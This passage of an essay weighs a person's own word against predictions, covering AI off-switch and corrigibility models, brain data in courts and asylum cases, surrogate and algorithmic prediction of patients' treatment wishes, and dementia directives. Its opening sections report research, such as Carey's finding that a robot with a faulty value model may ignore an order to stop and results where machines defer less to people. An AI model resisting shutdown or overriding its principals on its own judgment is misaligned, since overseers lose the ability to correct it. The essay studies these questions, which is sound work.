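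They suggested a trial period in which the robot follows every order while checking whether its model would have led it to the same action. If the model often fails this check, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when no features were missing. The clinic could run a similar trial by recording the app's predictions for some months while its doctors do what their patients ask.

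### What later work found

Later researchers found several situations in which uncertainty does not make a machine defer. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that a robot with an error in its model of what people value may ignore an order to stop, because it uses the faulty model to interpret the order. In one of his examples, this causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 averaged over all cases, while the most the robot can ever gain for its owner is 2. If its designers build in a rule that it must stop when told to, the owner gains 0.9 on average. The rule fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the owner can give the order.

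The clinic has a reason to make a patient's refusal binding under a fixed rule, because if the model weighs her refusal with its other evidence, an error in the model may also lead it to discount the refusal.

The person and the machine may also each know something that the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code suits, and only the owner knows which version she has. She reasons perfectly. If the assistant always waits for her decision, the average result is 1. If it waits only when the code is for the newer version, and immediately runs code for the older version, which does little harm on the wrong system, the average is 1.75.

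Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This supports telling the smoker about the app's evidence, because she can then combine it with what she knows about herself. But the proof assumes that she reasons perfectly and that the app shares all its evidence, not just a score. Garber and colleagues found that when communication is limited, it can even be best for a machine to defer less often.

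Neth showed that a small chance of a misleading answer can remove the reason for asking. Suppose the assistant is now 90 per cent sure that its owner would like the hotel, with all values from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking and following her answer is worth 40.5 if she is always right, and 40.5 − 41ε if her answer is misleading with probability ε. Once ε is above about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better by booking without asking. It could still listen to her before deciding, but if ε were 2 per cent, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

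*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that deferring to a person who makes mistakes is never the best choice for a machine with no uncertainty. A machine's uncertainty can therefore protect people's choices only if the machine is uncertain enough. Ensuring that is difficult for the same reason that it is difficult to specify what people want.

### Why she might keep the final say

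All these models treat an override as harmless if the result is good, but people may object to being overruled even then. Suppose an override costs the smoker an amount c whether or not the model is right. The threshold becomes

p > (L + c) / (G + L).

With G = 2, L = 10 and c = 1, it rises from 83 to 92 per cent. If c is 2, the same as the gain from a correct override, the doctor should not cancel her treatment even if the app is never wrong.

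The main reason to include such a penalty is autonomy, a person's claim to run her own life. The app may be right that the smoker is more disposed to smoke than to quit, but she is entitled to try to change that. The treatment is one way for her to live up to "I want to quit", in McGeer's sense, and the doctor could make the app's prediction come true by cancelling it.

Respecting a patient's autonomy doesn't always mean following her latest statement. Before treatment starts, she might tell her doctor to ignore any request to drop out during the first week. If she then asks him to cancel her appointments that week and he keeps them open, he is following the instruction she gave for this situation. But she only authorised him to wait a week, so he couldn't use the instruction to justify treating her by force or ignoring her requests for a year.

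The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher argued in 2009 that first-person authority is ethical: it concerns how people should treat one another and does not depend on how accurately they know their own minds. She was writing about trans people, whose statements about their gender are often treated as mistakes or lies. On Bettcher's account, someone who sincerely says what she feels or wants takes responsibility for that attitude, and nobody else may do this for her. An observer wrongs her by announcing what she really wants and treating that as settling the matter, even if she has been deceiving herself.

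This is a stronger basis for the smoker's final say than the claim that she cannot be mistaken, because it would hold however much the app improved. But it doesn't oblige the doctor to give her whatever she asks for. He can refuse to prescribe a drug he thinks would harm her without claiming that she doesn't want it. It also gives less guidance when other people must decide whether a statement is sincere before acting on it, as a court must when someone claims compensation for pain.

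Chandler asks whether it is fair to give an inference from brain data more authority than a person's own account. She warns that lawyers without scientific training find it hard to question expert evidence in court. The smoker would be in a similar position at the clinic. She could repeat that she feels no craving, but if the decoder's weights were wrong for her, she could not find the error.

*Knowing the Mind from Brain Data*, Chandler's second article, warns that such errors may fall mainly on minorities whom researchers have rarely included in their data, and that brain evidence could widen existing differences in who gets believed. If doctors already doubt one group of patients more than another, they may order scans mostly for the group they doubt, whose members would then bear most of the risk of being contradicted by a faulty decoder.

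### People who want brain evidence

Chandler also describes people who have asked for brain evidence because nobody believed them. Some Indian police forces use brain mapping, which records electrical activity from a suspect's head to find out whether he recognises details of a crime. It has been in use since at least 2002, although many forensic scientists in India criticise it. In Gujarat, a man accused of murder asked for the test when he applied for bail, arguing that the police investigation had been unfair and that he had no other way to show his innocence. In Kerala, a man accused of sexual assault offered to undergo any scientific test. The court found that a negligent investigation had let the real culprit escape and kept this man in jail for three years.

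These men wanted a test to support what they said because nobody had accepted their word. A rule that people's word always outranks their brain data would not have helped them. But brain mapping tests for recognition, not wants, and an unreliable test could just as easily have counted against them.

Even if people may use brain data to support their own statements and no one else may use it against them, their willingness to take the test can itself become evidence. In another Indian case, a judge reasoned that a guilty man would not have dared to challenge the police to test him. Judges who think this way may also become suspicious of anyone who refuses, and innocent people will then feel they have to agree.

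### Testing what asylum seekers say about their orientation

The same pressure arises when people seek asylum from persecution for being gay. Officials must decide whether an applicant is telling the truth about whom he is attracted to, and he may have little evidence except his word. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has limited how officials may check such claims.

In A, B and C, three people whose asylum claims the Dutch authorities had rejected argued that their own statements alone should settle their sexual orientation, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch*. The CJEU rejected that argument in December 2014, calling such statements "merely the starting point" and saying that they might need confirmation. But it also ruled that officials may not use intrusive tests of homosexuality, ask for videos as proof, or question applicants about the details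 of their sexual practices. Officials may not accept such tests or videos even from an applicant who offers them, according to ECRE (2014), a European network of refugee organisations. The court reasoned that if some applicants provided this evidence, others would in effect have to do the same.

The second case concerned F, a Nigerian man who applied for asylum in Hungary in April 2015. According to the CJEU's *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018), the authorities found no contradictions in his statements but rejected his claim because a psychologist who had given him personality tests could not confirm that he was gay. These were projective tests, which ask people to interpret something ambiguous, such as an inkblot. In January 2018 the court ruled that officials may not use such tests to check an applicant's sexual orientation, because the tests interfere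 too much with the applicant's private life. It added that the results were of limited reliability at best. The American Society of International Law notes that governments may still commission expert reports as long as these respect applicants' rights.

Neither ruling gives an asylum applicant the final say on his sexual orientation. Officials may still reject his account if it is inconsistent, but the court restricted how they can check it. A more accurate test might have weakened the case against the psychologist's report in F, because judges weigh an intrusion into private life against its usefulness. Greater accuracy would have made less difference in A, B and C, where the court objected that the tests violated human dignity. The court has not ruled on brain scans for sexual attraction, which would raise both objections.

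### International guidance on brain data

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, but it is not legally binding. It covers recordings of brain activity, as well as measurements such as eye movements when someone uses them to infer a mental state. It calls for free and informed consent and warns against employers using the technology to monitor staff.

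A person can consent to a recording without agreeing that the result should outweigh what she says. If the smoker accepts a scan as part of her treatment, the clinic should ask her beforehand which decisions the score may affect, and whether anyone may act on it if she disagrees with it.

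## Working out the wishes of people who cannot answer

Doctors cannot tell an unconscious patient what a model predicts she wants and then ask her again. But she also gives no present report that the prediction could contradict, so the model only has to do better than the other ways of working out what she would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not make their own decisions about important treatment when those decisions were needed.

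Doctors look first for an advance directive, a document in which a person says which treatments she would accept if she could no longer decide. Many people never write one, and those who do can't foresee every situation. In most American states, doctors then ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, for a "substituted judgment", the decision the patient would have made herself. The surrogate is an observer who relies on years of knowing the patient.

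### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' wishes about treatment. Researchers asked people who could still answer what they would want in imaginary situations, and separately asked each person's surrogate to predict the answer. One question was whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped during a coma after a stroke, with little chance of waking. Across 19,526 predictions from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no difference.

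More recent reviews give similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71 per cent between surrogates and patients, though individual results ranged from 33 to 100 per cent. In one study it covers, surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were considerably more accurate, so some conversations may help.

These percentages can make surrogates look better than they are. In a 2013 study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time about whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Of the five patients who did not want the drug, the surrogates identified one. A statistic called kappa corrects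 for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the predictions had nothing to do with the individual patients:

kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, found something similar among 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over. Eighty-one per cent correctly predicted whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if recovery was unlikely. But 95 per cent said they would refuse it themselves, so participants would have been right more often if they had all assumed their partner would refuse. Opinion was more divided on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and 27 per cent got their partner's wishes wrong. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes about treatment well. They predicted somewhat better than those who were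 less sure, but still made many mistakes.

Surrogates may make these mistakes even when they are trying to follow the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) suggests that surrogates' own attitudes to risk affect their predictions. A husband who would accept treatment for even the smallest chance of survival may find it hard to imagine his wife refusing it.

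### Predicting from what similar people want

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler compared surrogates with a simple rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. It uses nothing about the individual patient except her prognosis, yet on the scenarios with enough data for a comparison it was right 78.5 per cent of the time, while surrogates who knew the patient were right 78.4 per cent of the time. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

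In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into what they called a patient preference predictor. They proposed surveying many people about their treatment choices to find out how those choices vary with age, sex, religion and other characteristics. A doctor could then learn, for example, that 90 per cent of people like the patient would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had severe dementia. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler thought doctors might use the result to inform the discussion, as a default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or as a stronger default that only a compelling reason can override.

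In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else, and 21 of them supported using a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. But a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should decide how treatment decisions are made, even if the patient's preferences differ. Many surrogates may therefore accept that a predictor gives better evidence of a patient's wishes but still want to make the final decision themselves.

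Critics object that predicting a patient's wishes from group statistics does not respect her as an individual. A woman who disagrees with most people of her age and religion would get their answer instead of her own. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues first proposed a personalised predictor in 2024 to meet this objection, and they defend it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They would further train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records or answers to questionnaires. Doctors and relatives could then ask it what she would want. Ideally she would have agreed to this use of her data while she still could.

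Earp and colleagues give the example of a man who once wrote in an email that a friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. The predictor could cite the email as a reason. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if such an email exists, the family should read it directly, because it shows more of what he meant. If he wrote nothing relevant, the model can only base its prediction on what other people want, even though its output is worded as if it expressed his own wishes.

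Marchegiani's argument is convincing where one clear statement exists, though the family might still need software to find it among thousands of messages. It is less convincing where the evidence is many weak hints that no relative could put together. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model can use such hints to predict a person's wishes better than group statistics can, and Earp and colleagues have not yet finished and formally tested their own prototype.

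### What the first tests found

The closest test so far used real people's wishes about CPR. Starke and colleagues, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the same survey that Meier and colleagues drew on. They built one model from basic facts such as age, another from information likely to be in medical records and a third from more detailed personal preferences. They tested each model on people whose answers they had not used to build it. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their partners did, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time.

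The best model is a real improvement on partners' predictions, but only a small improvement on always guessing "yes". In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63 per cent of people wanted CPR, so that guess would have been right 63 per cent of the time. If the proportion was similar in the larger sample, the best model was only about seven percentage points more accurate than the guess.

A predictor of this quality would be more useful for supporting a surrogate than for overruling one. Suppose the surrogate is right 68 per cent of the time and the predictor 70.6 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that each is equally accurate about people who want CPR and people who don't. When they agree, they are right in

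(0.68 × 0.706) / (0.68 × 0.706 + 0.32 × 0.294) ≈ 84 per cent

of cases. When they disagree, the predictor is right only 53 per cent of the time.

Tests of language models have used less realistic data. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues ran two studies with artificial patients, whose choices they generated from data on real patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, they showed GPT-4 how each of 50 patients had chosen between two cancer treatments in 28 cases and had it predict 20 more choices. It was right 70.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected from guessing. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), it predicted choices between donor kidneys by 605 patients. It was right 75.5 per cent of the time when given one of the patient's earlier choices and 80 per cent when given five. The choices in the kidney study were generated with a statistical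 formula, and real people's choices may be harder to predict.

Results were worse for predicting which of two patients a person would choose to receive a donated kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's decisions did little or nothing to help them predict the others. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right about 82 per cent of the time when people had to pick one patient. The examples therefore contained enough information, but the language models did not use it. These were moral judgements about strangers, so the result may not apply to choices about one's own treatment.

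### Scoring predictions on people who can still answer

All these tests compare a prediction with what someone says while she is well enough to answer. A post on a BMJ blog describes how developers of a resuscitation predictor struggled to decide whether it should predict the instruction in the patient's records, the one she would have wanted there, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on after talking it over.

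The difference between stated and extrapolated preferences matters because what people say they want can depend on false beliefs. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues found that Swiss adults who overestimated how many people survive CPR were more likely to want it. A predictor trained on such answers would be marked correct for predicting that a patient wants CPR, even if she would refuse it once she knew the odds.

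Wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. A healthy person who says she would rather die than live with a severe disability may feel differently after living with one for some months. The tests don't show whether predictors or relatives anticipate such changes in people who can no longer speak.

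Researchers can ask patients who recover whether a surrogate chose as they would have, but they cannot ask those who die. In *Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent*, 88 per cent of former intensive care patients agreed that they would have made the same decision as the surrogate who entered them in a medical trial. Patients with a better quality of life were more likely to agree, which suggests that some were judging the decision by how things had turned out.

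As another partial check, Earp and colleagues propose studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would make predictions from earlier data alone, then compare them with what each person says shortly before losing capacity and, if she regains it, afterwards. This would test predictors on people much more like those who need them, although it still couldn't show what anyone wants while unable to answer.

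### Patients who may be able to answer after all

Some patients who seem unresponsive can understand what people say to them. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 353 people with brain injuries. They asked the patients to imagine an activity, such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and then to stop. They used fMRI, EEG or both to see whether brain activity changed in step with the instructions.

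Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) followed the instructions in this way. The proportion may differ in ordinary hospitals, because these patients had reached specialised research centres. The test detected only 43 of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, so a patient who fails it may still be aware.

A patient who can follow an instruction may still be unable to answer questions. In 2010 Martin Monti, Adrian Owen and colleagues put yes-or-no questions about his family to a man who had seemed to be in a vegetative state. They asked him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. He answered five of the six questions correctly, and the brain scan showed no clear response to the sixth. Because each answer had its own mental task, the researchers could tell a "no" from a failure to reply.

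Before doctors treated a "yes" from such a patient as a decision to continue or stop treatment, they would have to show that the method works for that patient by asking questions with known answers, some "yes" and some "no". The people interpreting the scans should not know the answers, given what happened with facilitated communication and with the retracted claims about locked-in patients. Repeating a question also helps. If a patient's answers are right 85 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority answer from five attempts will be right 97 per cent of the time. But if she is confused that day, all five answers may be wrong.

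Doctors also need to know whether she understands the choice. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a person to be able to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate a decision. A reliable "yes" shows only that she can communicate. Doctors could test her understanding by asking whether particular statements about the treatment are true. They could then check her decision by asking on another day with the question reversed, so that the same wish requires the opposite answer.

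It is hardest to find out whether she is weighing things up, because she cannot give reasons in her own words. The doctors have to suggest reasons for her to accept or reject, which may influence her. A reliable answer that she is in pain may be enough to justify giving her a painkiller. A reliable answer that she wants life support withdrawn would not be enough to justify withdrawing it, unless she had also shown that she understood what would follow. If her answers fall short of that, they are still evidence of what she wants, and whoever decides for her should take them into account.

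### An earlier directive and a contented patient

People with dementia can often say what they want, but what they say may conflict with what they wrote years earlier. The standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump at random, and she painted nearly the same picture again and again. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known.

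In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia. Suppose that, while well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a painting class, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes her life as a whole good. He argued that Margo can no longer form such convictions, so her earlier ones still count, and that respecting her autonomy means letting her decide in advance how her life should end.

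Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She pointed out that people who write directives may know little about what living with dementia is like, and that once Margo is ill, she can no longer learn more and revise hers. She added that many people care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a consistent overall shape. Dresser thought doctors should treat Margo because she enjoys her life now and, without treatment, would lose it for the sake of values that no longer mean anything to her.

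Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that both of them underestimated many patients. Someone who has forgotten much of her past may still value things and not merely enjoy them. She may be proud of helping others, for example. If so, her present wishes are more than urges, and Dworkin's own reasoning would support listening to them. This is a good reply for patients in the earlier stages, but it offers less guidance for someone who only enjoys her painting.

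More accurate predictions would not settle the dispute, because Margo's document and her present enjoyment can both be good evidence, but of different wants. A model trained on emails she wrote before her illness would predict what the earlier Margo would have said, so relying on it alone would mean siding with Dworkin. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences a person held when she was last able to decide for herself, though they say others should ask about her current attitudes too.

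A Dutch court decided such a case in 2019. A woman with dementia had asked in writing for euthanasia, but when people raised it in the nursing home, she sometimes said that it was not yet time. In 2016 her doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her and then gave her a lethal injection while relatives held her still. The court acquitted the doctor of murder because the doctor had followed the written request. Dresser's objection seems especially strong here, since the woman could still say something about whether she wanted to die and the doctor did not ask her that day.

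### Legal standards for deciding on someone's behalf

The Mental Capacity Act requires anyone who decides for a person without capacity to act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. They must also consult people such as her carers where practical. Doctors must follow a valid advance refusal of treatment that covers the situation. A refusal can become invalid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, so Margo's doctors would have to ask whether her behaviour counts.

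The main criticism of the Act is that it lists the person's wishes among the things to consider without setting how much weight they should carry. In 2015 Mr Justice Peter Jackson refused to let a hospital amputate the foot of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness, who firmly opposed the operation although he was likely to die without it. Three years earlier, the same judge had authorised doctors to feed a 32-year-old woman with severe anorexia against her will. He had reasons for deciding the cases differently, including her chance of recovery, but nobody could have predicted both results from the Act alone. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended giving a person's wishes particular weight. Parliament did not include this when it amended the Act in 2019.

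The United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to replace the best-interests standard altogether. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), it says that people with disabilities should get support to make their own decisions. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after significant efforts, those acting for her should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. They might draw on her letters, her habits, what her friends say and how she reacts now. An English judge would use much the same evidence for an unconscious patient, but may conclude that something else would be better for her, which the committee's standard does not allow.

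Critics of the General Comment, including many psychiatrists, argue that it could leave people without protection when an illness makes them want something that would harm them. It also gives little guidance when someone's will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed that "will" should mean a person's lasting commitments and "preferences" her current inclinations, and that her will should normally come first. His proposal would favour Margo's document, and anyone who agrees with Dresser's objection to Dworkin would reject the proposal for the same reason.
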